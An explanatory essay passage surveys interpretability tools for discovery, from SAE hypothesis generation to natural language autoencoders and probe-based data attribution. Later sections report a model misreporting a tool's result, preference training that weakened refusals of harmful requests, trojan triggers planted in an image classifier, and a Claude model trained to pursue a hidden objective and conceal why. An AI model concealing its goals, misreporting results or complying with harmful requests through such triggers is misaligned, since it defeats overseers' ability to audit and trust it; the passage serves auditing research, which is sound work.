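The researchers compared it with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGenic, the closest to simply reading the data, shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. A hypothesis counted as significant if it helped predict the outcome on held-out texts after controlling for the method's other 19.

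| Method | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Cost on the speeches | Time on the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGenic | 20 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

HypotheSAEs had a much smaller lead in prediction. On the speeches, its 20 hypotheses together had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for HypoGenic's, and on the reviews HypoGenic predicted slightly better. Counting significant hypotheses favors methods that find many different patterns, which is reasonable if a social scientist wants leads to investigate. One of HypoGenic's best review hypotheses, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", is almost the same as a low rating.

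The comparison wasn't perfectly even. To limit costs, NLParam and HypoGenic used at most 20,000 training texts, a small part of the reviews and speeches. HypoGenic also proposed its hypotheses with a smaller language model than the one HypotheSAEs used to label its features. The headlines give the fairest comparison in terms of training data, because every method could use all the examples. HypotheSAEs had its largest lead there, with 15 significant hypotheses compared with 5, 3 and 1 for the other methods.

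Some of the SAE's findings are obvious, such as that Yelp reviewers who say they plan to return give higher ratings. More surprisingly, headlines did worse when they asked the reader a direct question, with a separation score of −0.12. But NLParam and HypoGenic both reported that rhetorical questions did worse, so an SAE wasn't needed to find this. None of the baselines found that headlines about helping a community got fewer clicks, though an earlier study had found the broader pattern that positive words reduced clicks.

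Movva, Peng and colleagues checked for novelty much as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with mug shots. For the speeches, they took 300 phrases that earlier researchers had linked to one party or the other. Counts of those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised it to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 still helped after the researchers accounted for the phrases. For the headlines, adding the 15 significant hypotheses to five from an earlier language-model study raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70.

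A list of 300 phrases is a fairly weak baseline, since a classifier trained on all the words in 114,000 speeches would probably predict party better. The classifier would still have trouble showing a speaker's attitude to a topic, which the SAE labels did well. For example, the phrase "oil companies" was associated with Democrats, but a count doesn't show whether they were praising or criticising the companies. The corresponding SAE hypothesis was that Democrats criticise them.

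### What people reward in chatbot responses

Companies train chatbots partly on human preferences. A person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the chatbot learns to produce responses like the chosen ones. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used SAEs to find out what people preferred in seven datasets of such choices. They trained each SAE on the difference between the two responses' embeddings, with a dictionary of only 32 features.

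The obvious finding is that people like direct, relevant answers and clear formatting. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 percentage points lower. Earlier studies had also found that formatting matters.

More surprisingly, the SAE revealed that in the same dataset, responses emphasising environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist. When the researchers read the examples, they concluded that annotators had probably rejected these responses because sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. A model trained on the data could still learn to avoid the subject even when somebody asks about it.

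The finding with the clearest practical use came from LMArena, where users vote on responses from competing chatbots. Users strongly disliked refusals and often chose a toxic response instead. The researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly activated the refusal feature. This raised the accuracy of a model trained on the votes from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing gives 25%, and barely changed its other scores.

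Inverse Constitutional AI, a prompting method, missed this preference and found fewer significant preferences overall than the SAE. However, Movva, Milli and colleagues mention that another method, which prompts language models and clusters their answers, also found votes for unsafe responses on LMArena. Other researchers had already seen that training on LMArena data made models less safe. Anyone following up on that result could have searched for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counted how often those responses lost. The SAE was useful because it found the pattern without anyone having to suspect refusals first.

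### Keeping length from taking over

A sceptic would expect interpretability methods to find response length, which matters in preference data because people often choose the longer response. Movva, Milli and colleagues found that features resembling length appear as preferences unless the analysis accounts for length. Without that adjustment, many other properties can look popular only because they make responses longer.

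Suppose the longer response in a pair wins 70% of the time, whatever it contains, and the response with headings is longer in 800 of 1,000 pairs. The response with headings will win 0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 200 = 620 pairs, or 62%, even if nobody cares about headings.

To separate the two effects, the researchers included the difference in word count in the regression for each feature:

P(the first response wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

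Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts the total into a probability. The coefficient β measures the association between the feature and winning for responses of equal length. In the example with headings, β would be about zero.

This control removes the simplest version of the problem, but it assumes that each extra word changes the total by the same amount. If people like longer responses up to 300 words and then lose patience, the estimate for a feature common in very long responses could still include some of the effect of length. The control also slightly changes what the regression measures. Presenting both sides of an argument takes more words, but the regression compares a balanced response with a one-sided response of the same length. A chatbot's designer may care about the whole effect, including that of the extra words.

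HypotheSAEs compared headlines for the same article, which keeps the subject constant but not the length. Its regressions controlled for the other hypotheses and, in the tests of novelty, for earlier findings, but not for word count, so some of its hypotheses could partly reflect headline length.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extended the method to let researchers account for any property they choose. Its example is national parks, which appeared to be a partisan subject in an earlier study of political language. States with a lot of public land happen to lean towards one party, and their politicians talk about parks because their states have them. To correct for this, Xu, Liu and Ai group the texts, here by state, and subtract each group's average from both the features and the outcome, which leaves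 only differences within each state. Grouping texts by length would work in the same way.

They tested this on summaries of congressional bills, arranged into two collections with known differences in subject. They aimed to recover the differences in social policy when bills on that subject were rare in one collection. In the hardest version, the adjusted SAE method, which also gave rare groups more weight, scored 0.53, compared with 0.68 for the best possible choice. Ordinary SAE selection scored 0.23, the same as a random baseline. A language model asked to find the differences directly scored below 0.1, even when given the same grouping information.

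In a second test, the differences between the two collections reversed over time. A subject common in the first collection before 2011 was common in the second afterwards, so the differences cancelled out across the whole period. This is the exclusive-or problem again, because neither the subject nor the date alone predicts the collection. Only a version of the method that multiplied each feature by the date recovered the differences, and it worked because the researchers already knew that the date might matter. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, but researchers still have to search through their combinations.

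### Comparing SAEs with language models as readers

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose SAE that Goodfire had already trained on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. For each text, they recorded the highest activation of each of about 61,000 labelled features. To compare two datasets, they subtracted the frequency of each feature in one from its frequency in the other. Their baseline was a language model that read matching pairs of texts, proposed differences, then summarised or grouped its proposals.

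Both methods were applied to responses from ten recent chatbots. The SAE's most surprising result was that Grok-4, a model from xAI, clarified ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than the others. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton ended with a question about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out that no basket had been mentioned. On average, the SAE's hypotheses corresponded to larger differences in frequency than those from the language-model baselines, which used two to eight times as many tokens.

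The SAE tended to propose specific properties, such as asking a clarifying question, while the language model proposed broader ones, such as flawed reasoning. Both kinds could be useful, but a judge can identify a clarifying question much more reliably than flawed reasoning. The larger differences the SAE found may therefore come partly from proposing properties that are easy to count. The SAE's hypotheses were also better mainly when one model was compared with many. In other comparisons, the two methods gave similar results.

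Another task was to find concepts that unexpectedly occur together. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones, including Croatian texts full of emojis and slang discussions of baseball rules. The SAE method found these combinations. A language model given the same texts found the combinations on some runs but not others, depending on the order of the texts.

On the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, the method found that question-and-answer writing tends to be about software. This is obvious to anyone who reads the list of sources, because the programming forum Stack Exchange supplied much of the collection. The method found a stranger pattern in the training data for a model called Tulu-3, where responses to mathematical prompts containing lists often included the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline missed this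 pattern. Tulu-3 also used the phrase when the researchers tested it on new prompts, even in response to some programming questions, while a related Llama model never did.

The strange phrase appeared because the people who built the dataset had told the model that wrote the responses to use it, an instruction they described in their paper. Jiang and colleagues don't compare their method with a count of repeated phrases. A count would probably have ranked the phrase near the top, but would have been less useful for working out which prompts trigger it.

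They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their main language-model reader to keep costs down. More recent comparisons are less favourable to SAEs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared an SAE pipeline with one built only from language models and found the language-model pipeline competitive.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) introduces ExperiGen, in which one language model proposes hypotheses and another tests them by running code. ExperiGen had the highest accuracy in nine of ten comparisons, with relative improvements of 6–17% over earlier methods, including HypotheSAEs. One of its hypotheses depended on how a comment ranked against others in the same thread. HypotheSAEs can't represent such a hypothesis because its features describe one text at a time. HypotheSAEs could still produce a more varied list,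 since accuracy doesn't measure how many distinct patterns a method finds. But the advantage HypotheSAEs had over the language models of 2024 doesn't extend to every way of using newer ones.

### When an ordinary probe finds the same errors

The most useful test for sceptics is in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising happy tweets or the names of basketball players, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Some classifiers used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and others used the activations directly. As a practitioner would, the researchers picked the best method for each task on one set of examples, then measured its performance on another. Adding SAE classifiers to the available methods slightly reduced average performance. SAE classifiers also didn't help consistently when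 training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

Along the way, however, the SAEs seemed to reveal problems in two of the datasets. One was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature that activated on ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels, and the mismatched sentences often did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them.

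The other dataset contained writing by people and by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it activated mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers counted the final tokens and found that AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. A classifier could use this quirk without learning anything about how AI writes.

The researchers then checked whether logistic regression on the ordinary activations would have revealed the same problems, and it did in both cases. It flagged many mislabelled sentences of the same kind in CoLA. When they ran the human-or-AI classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. They already knew what to look for by then, so the comparison is less convincing than if separate teams had each used one method.

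Someone could also have found these problems without using any activations. Counting final characters takes minutes, and the vote that confirmed the errors in CoLA could also have found them. But they would have needed a reason to try these checks, which the SAE provided.

One result favoured the SAE. On the CoLA sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature was right much more often than logistic regression, plausibly because the regression had learned from the wrong labels while the SAE had learned its features without any labels. But all the classifiers had about the same accuracy across the whole test set. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and the feature does 30 percentage points better than the regression on those, it must do about 10 points worse on the rest. Someone using it to look for labelling errors would catch more of them but also have more false alarms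 to check. Some of the 25% may also be mistakes by the language models, since native speakers in an earlier study disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since used SAE hypothesis generation to look for signs of AI writing, and reports that they make strong classifiers. If one of those signs were a full stop at the end of a text, someone reading the list could remove it before relying on the detector.

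### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, try to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that SAEs do badly when the researcher supplies the concept, as in "does this text mention dogs?", and well when the researcher is trying to find the concept, as in "what makes people click on a headline?" Several of them also developed HypotheSAEs, one of their two main examples of success.

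Their explanation for the bad results is fairly convincing. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain more information about dogs than is already available to a classifier with access to those activations. However, the classifier needs somebody to provide examples of dogs, while an SAE produces thousands of concepts before anyone has chosen one. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that SAE features can show that several separate concepts contribute to a label, whereas a classifier combines everything that predicts the label into one direction.

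The two faulty datasets complicate this argument. Nobody had specified punctuation or labelling errors in advance, so both were unknown concepts in the relevant sense, yet an ordinary probe revealed them. SAEs have also done well on known concepts. Jiang and colleagues used SAE features to search for texts with a property that the user names, and the features matched or beat the alternatives. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding search returned a text about loops, while the SAE search returned one that kept repeating the same French words. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs sometimes work well on known concepts, and present their distinction as a guide to where SAEs have an advantage.

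It is also hard to define an unknown concept. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer to the question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it attracts clicks. This definition is sensible, but it makes length an unknown concept for anybody who hasn't thought to measure it, so an SAE that returned only length, punctuation and formatting would meet it.

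SAEs are often criticized for their poor results as classifiers, but these are weak evidence about their value for discovery, because the two tasks have different alternatives. For discovery, the alternatives are word counts, topic models and language models that read the data. HypotheSAEs did well against the versions of these that its developers tried, and ExperiGen later did better than HypotheSAEs on prediction. It is therefore reasonable to use an SAE to generate ideas, but finding a previously unknown concept with one doesn't show that an SAE was the best way to find it.

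### Fish and butterflies

The same approach can work on images, where there are no words to count and simple baselines are harder to design. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on activations from DINOv3, a model that learns from images without labels. They first checked whether single features matched objects that people had outlined in photographs. On a score where 1 is perfect, the basic SAE averaged 0.22, and the best of three older methods for summarising data averaged 0.09.

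Part of that gap may arise because the SAE had 16,384 features that could match each object, while the best older method had only 256 components. This can't be the whole explanation, because a clustering method with 16,384 clusters scored only 0.03. A dictionary of 16,384 random directions would be a better control, since random directions did surprisingly well at matching concepts in Gemma.

Another SAE, trained on 56,300 photographs of fish, learned features for heads, eyes and fins without labels for body parts. It was better at recovering parts that covered more of the images. This limits its use for discovery, because a trait that biologists have overlooked is likely to be small or rare.

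The most realistic test used *Heliconius* butterflies. Two of the species, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved wing patterns so similar that they can be almost impossible to tell apart, although biologists have identified some subtle differences over many decades. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 images and ranked the features by how well each one separated the species in three pairs of lookalikes:

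selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

Features with AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.8, because they separate the species equally well in opposite directions. Like the screen Guyon and Elisseeff described, this one tests features one at a time, but it uses SAE features instead of measured properties.

A butterfly expert on the team examined the five highest-ranked features for each pair. Three to five of them matched known differences, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing, always including the top-ranked feature. The *H. melpomene* image that scored highest on a feature tracking the shape of the hindwing rays turned out to be an *H. erato* mislabeled in the collection.

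As with CoLA, an ordinary classifier might well have flagged the same butterfly by predicting a different label. The study compares SAEs with simpler methods on everyday photographs but not on the butterflies, so it doesn't show that an SAE was necessary.

Beattie and colleagues describe their results as rediscovery and leave new biological findings to future work. The obvious starting point is the highly ranked features that matched no known trait. Each could be a difference that biologists have missed, or a result of how people photographed the specimens. An expert could find out which by measuring the same difference in butterflies from another collection.

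## A language-switching fault traced to training data

The mislabelled butterfly and the stray full stops were faults in datasets that researchers were studying for other reasons. A fault in training data can also make a finished model behave strangely, and the developer may notice the behaviour before finding the fault. Early versions of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new interpretability method led researchers to a likely cause, a set of training examples with replies in the wrong language.

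### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, and each starts as a copy of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Unlike an SAE, whose features somebody has to label, an NLA can use any words, and people can read its output directly.

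Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one:

L = E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here V(h) is the verbaliser's text, the reconstructor R turns that text back into an activation, and E is the average over many activations and texts. Ordinary training can correct the reconstructor's errors directly because its output is numerical. The verbaliser outputs words, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to good reconstructions.

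The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6–0.8.

The loss doesn't require readable English, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be processing at the end of a passage. After this step alone, the two parts explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance. Later, the researchers checked for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information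 was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### From a Russian reply to the training data

An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message that began "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka". A language model reads from left to right, so its activation at "next" can reflect only the first six words, which don't include "vodka". The obvious guess, that the model associated vodka with Russia, therefore couldn't explain any sign of Russian in that activation.

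Anthropic published explanations for this message in February 2026 in the system card for Opus 4.6, its report on its tests of the model. The system card calls the tool an "activation oracle". The explanation at "next" included "the text opens with Russian", and the one at "sitting" described "broken English, likely translated from Russian". An SAE feature for Russia also activated at "next".

The SAE feature is useful support because the verbaliser started as an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and may have learned from the same faulty examples. If so, it might have tended to write "Russian" even when the activation contained little about Russia. An SAE feature is a much simpler calculation on the activation, so it is less likely to introduce that kind of error.

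Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, so the Russian reply didn't depend on the word "vodka". This black-box test doesn't show that the early representation of Russian caused the reply.

The researchers could have tested that with a method they used in another case, where Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited explanation. Adding the difference to the model's own activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. They report no similar edit from "Russian" to "English".

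The researchers checked whether the pattern held more widely, using five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They searched the verbaliser's explanations for names of languages. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, well before the model began to write, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. So the verbaliser wasn't mentioning foreign languages at random. However, all five conversations ended in a switch. If the explanations also mentioned Russian when the model answered a Russian speaker in English, a representation of Russian wouldn't be enough to explain the fault.

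Because the foreign language appeared so early and so persistently, the researchers suspected the fine-tuning data, the example conversations from which a model learns how to respond. They thought somebody might have translated foreign prompts into English and left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the original language from small traces of translation and reply in it. They later found training data that matched this description.

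### What the account leaves out

The order of publication supports Anthropic's version. The system card described the switching and the explanations in February without naming a cause, and the paper named one in May. In the paper's introduction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the explanations led them to the faulty data. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), makes the softer claim that NLAs "helped" researchers discover the faulty data.

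None of these accounts covers how long the investigation took, how many examples were faulty, how they were found or whether anyone tried a simpler method first. The summary's claim that the data caused the switching is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report testing it by removing the examples and retraining the model.

The paper describes a second fault, in which Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer to a maths problem even though its working led to the right one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs helped trace this to training data too, but they had suspected before using NLAs that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers.

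### Searching for mismatched languages

Dataset inspection could have found the faulty examples, because a program that identifies the language of each prompt and reply could list every pair that doesn't match. The model was producing the same mismatch, which suggests this search.

The list would also contain legitimate pairs, such as requests for translations. If a million training examples included 5,000 legitimate mismatches and 500 faulty ones, the search would return 5,500 pairs, and one in eleven would be faulty. Anyone who read 50 of them at random would see four or five faulty ones on average, which is probably enough to notice the problem.

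Someone still has to think of searching the data for the faulty examples, since the switching could have had other causes, such as a later stage of training that happened to reward foreign-language replies. The phrase "likely translated from Russian" narrows the possibilities considerably because it nearly describes those examples.

During Opus 4.6's training, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts of the model's behaviour and flag anything surprising or concerning. The concerns listed in the system card don't include language switching. This omission is weak evidence against dataset inspection, because the transcripts recorded the model's behaviour rather than the examples it had learned from.

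Another simple approach is to have a strong language model read the prompts. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) tested something similar with 849 English essays by people with nine different first languages. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, guessed the writer's first language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen did with either. A model that strong might well have recognised the message about vodka as a translation, though it would also have needed to connect the translation with the training data.

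Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a tool that answers researchers' questions would have been less useful here. Their better argument is that a tool asked about Russian might give a plausible guess, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence that the activation contains it. They also argue that it is hard to imagine which question would have led to the same observation, but a researcher who had seen a Russian reply would naturally ask which first language the model attributes to the user.

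Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors. Anthropic wanted its NLA for general audits, so most of the training compute shouldn't be attributed to this one investigation. Running the NLA on a short message takes fairly little compute, about 500 tokens of explanation for each token of the message, but the researchers consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

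The right idea probably came from the NLA, but nobody knows how much time that saved. It saved almost none if a data engineer would have compared the languages of prompts and replies right away.

### Invented details

The NLA's statement "The text opens with Russian" is false, because the message opens in English. It was useful only because the researchers took it as a sign that the activation contained something about Russian. NLAs often make such false statements, which the researchers call confabulation. One explanation for the couplet about a rabbit quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the text.

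To learn which claims to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split explanations into claims and check each one against the original text. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA identified the right dynasty but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

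The researchers read explanations for repeated themes, check details against the text, and try to confirm their conclusions with another method. They did this when Opus 4.6 said a tool had returned 491, although they had rigged it to return 492. The explanations mentioned deception at the false report but not before it. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output, showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer more than on the tool's. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

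The finding about Russian passes these checks fairly well. It is a broad theme, it recurs throughout the transcript, and both an SAE feature and the training data support it. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text. They don't know how often an NLA is wrong about the model's reasoning, which is usually what an investigator wants to learn about.

Good reconstruction doesn't solve this problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by making one claim in each explanation false. The original explanations picked out the right activation from 40 candidates 95.0% of the time, and the altered ones 94.9%. A false claim increased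 the error in the rebuilt activation's direction by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for an explanation of a different activation. Training on reconstruction therefore barely penalises the verbaliser for a single fluent false claim.

Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the explanations became vague. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead replaced the single rebuilt activation with a model of all the activations compatible with an explanation, and rewarded the verbaliser when the real activation was likely under that model. Confabulation grew less, and the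 explanations stayed about as informative.

Even a true explanation may not show why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict which edits to a prompt will change a model's behaviour, much as the champagne test did. NLAs and two other tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. NLAs had helped in Anthropic's test, where they raised an investigator's success rate on a deliberately misaligned model from under 3% to 12–15%. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims about causes that the edits confirmed. An investigator who reads "Russian" in an explanation still has to work out whether it affects the reply.

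### Tracing harmful answers with a probe

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in April 2026, went further in testing the link between training data and behaviour. It studied OLMo 2 7B, an open language model from the research institute Ai2. One stage of OLMo's training used 378,000 pairs of responses to teach the model to prefer the accepted response in each pair to the rejected one. Afterwards, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused if they included a formatting instruction. For example, it wrote false information about a competitor 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit, and never without the limit. In its account of the work, Ai2 (2026) notes that training can improve a model overall and still weaken a safeguard in a particular context.

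Goodfire first noticed the problem because many such prompts in a public collection of chatbot conversations had the same format. It used the probe to find which training pairs caused it.

The probe here is a direction, not a trained classifier. For each of 150 harmful prompts, Goodfire ran the model's old refusal and its new harmful answer through the earlier version of the model, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the first average from the second. The average of these differences is the probe, b. For each training pair, it subtracted the rejected response's activations from the accepted response's in the same way to get d, then ranked the pairs by

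cos(b, d) = b · d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

If b is (2, 1), a pair with d = (4, 2) scores 1 because it pushes the model in the same direction as the harmful change, and a pair with d = (−2, −1) scores −1 because it pushes the opposite way. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused.

Goodfire then changed the data and retrained the model, the step missing from Anthropic's account. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their accepted and rejected labels reduced harmful answers by 78%. This is good evidence that the pairs contributed to the behaviour.

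Goodfire compared the probe with random removal, a language model that scored the toxicity of both responses in each pair, and LESS. LESS is an established method that uses gradients to estimate the influence of each training example. The probe did best when it removed 30,000 pairs, but the language model and LESS both did better than the probe at the smallest number removed.

Goodfire puts the cost of ranking all the data at about $30 for the probe, $320 for LESS and $500 for the language model. The $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find the 150 suitable prompts, Goodfire generated 8,000 candidates. It then sampled 100 responses to each candidate with the formatting instruction and 100 without it, from each of two versions of the model. A language model had to score all 3.2 million responses, more than four times the 756,000 in the training pairs. LESS used the same 150 prompts,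 but the toxicity baseline didn't need them. The probe may still be cheaper if a developer already has suitable prompts or can find them with fewer samples.

A sceptic would also want a simpler baseline, which Goodfire doesn't report trying. The highest-ranked pairs had a refusal as the rejected response, so someone could search rejected responses for phrases such as "I can't assist with that" and select the pairs with harmful prompts. They would need to check the prompt because some pairs rightly teach a model not to refuse harmless requests, and removing those could make it too cautious. Goodfire's own filtering may have had this effect to a small degree. The paper's main text reports no harm on a test of excessive refusals, but its appendix reports a slight increase.

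Twenty language models had supplied responses, and the largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that included a response from any of four of them. This isn't directly comparable with removing 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data, because dropping four models would remove about 37% of the pairs if all 20 contributed equally. The ranking methods also picked different sets of four.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses probes or SAE features, rather than individual test examples, to trace behaviour to training data. Both approaches need someone to specify the behaviour or concept first. Goodfire also tried to find behaviours without specifying them, by grouping test prompts and training pairs whose differences in activations were similar. One group showed that the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests, but Goodfire doesn't claim that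 this method would have rediscovered the role of the formatting instructions. Counting how often the two versions of the model refused the same prompts might also have revealed the general change, without using activations.

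## Hidden behaviours planted in models as a test

Nobody knew in advance what was wrong with Opus 4.6 or OLMo, so we can't tell how many other faults the same tools missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model and asking investigators to find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can count failures as well as successes, and they can compare tools by giving the same model to investigators with different ones.

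### Trojans in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each trojan makes the network give a wrong answer when a trigger is present. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were textures applied to the whole image, such as elephant skin. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". Accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

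Clean photographs contain no pasted smileys, so nobody could discover the smiley rule by inspecting them. The sceptic's plot cannot work here, but only because the investigator doesn't get the altered training images. The researchers pasted a picture into one training image in 3,000. An average class makes up one image in 1,000, so if that rate applies to each trojan, about a quarter of the training images labelled "bullfrog" would contain a smiley, and anyone who browsed them would notice.

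The object triggers are less well hidden. Forks appear in ordinary photographs of food, and the fork trigger worked on about 31% of test images. Someone could collect the images that the network misclassified as cicadas and notice the forks. Casper and colleagues did not test this black-box method, but they say that studying how a network handles a dataset may work as well as an interpretability tool.

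Attribution methods can't reveal a trigger that is missing from the images they score. Casper and colleagues therefore gave 16 of them images that contained the pasted pictures, and tested only whether the methods highlighted the right place. The published version scores each map by its correlation with the trigger's true location, which fixes the problem with blank maps in Casper's earlier scoring. A map that marks the trigger perfectly and gives every other pixel a faint 0.1 now gets a perfect score. Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion method was the only one that consistently beat an edge detector. Five others beat the edge detector on average, but only slightly.

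Occlusion covers part of an image and records how much the output changes, so it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Four of the other five methods also use only inputs and outputs. Only one of the ten methods that use gradients beat the edge detector on average, so looking inside the network was mostly a disadvantage on this test.

Image-synthesis tools don't need a picture of the trigger. They adjust an artificial image until it strongly produces the wrong answer, in the hope that the result will resemble the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images for every trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Averaging their results by type of trigger shows large differences:

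| Images shown | Pasted pictures | Textures | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single tool | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature visualisation of the wrong answer | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The best single tool, which Casper had helped develop earlier, alters images through an image generator, so its results look fairly natural. It worked well for objects, with 98% of people recognising the fork. On textures, people did worse than guessing even when they saw the results of all nine tools together, so the images were probably misleading them. The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier than a real investigation, where nobody has a list containing the answer.

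### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a version of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training in place of human judges. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model was first trained on invented documents about a paper, supposedly from Oxford University, that listed 52 mistaken preferences shared by all reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An investigator therefore had to find the common cause of seemingly unrelated habits.

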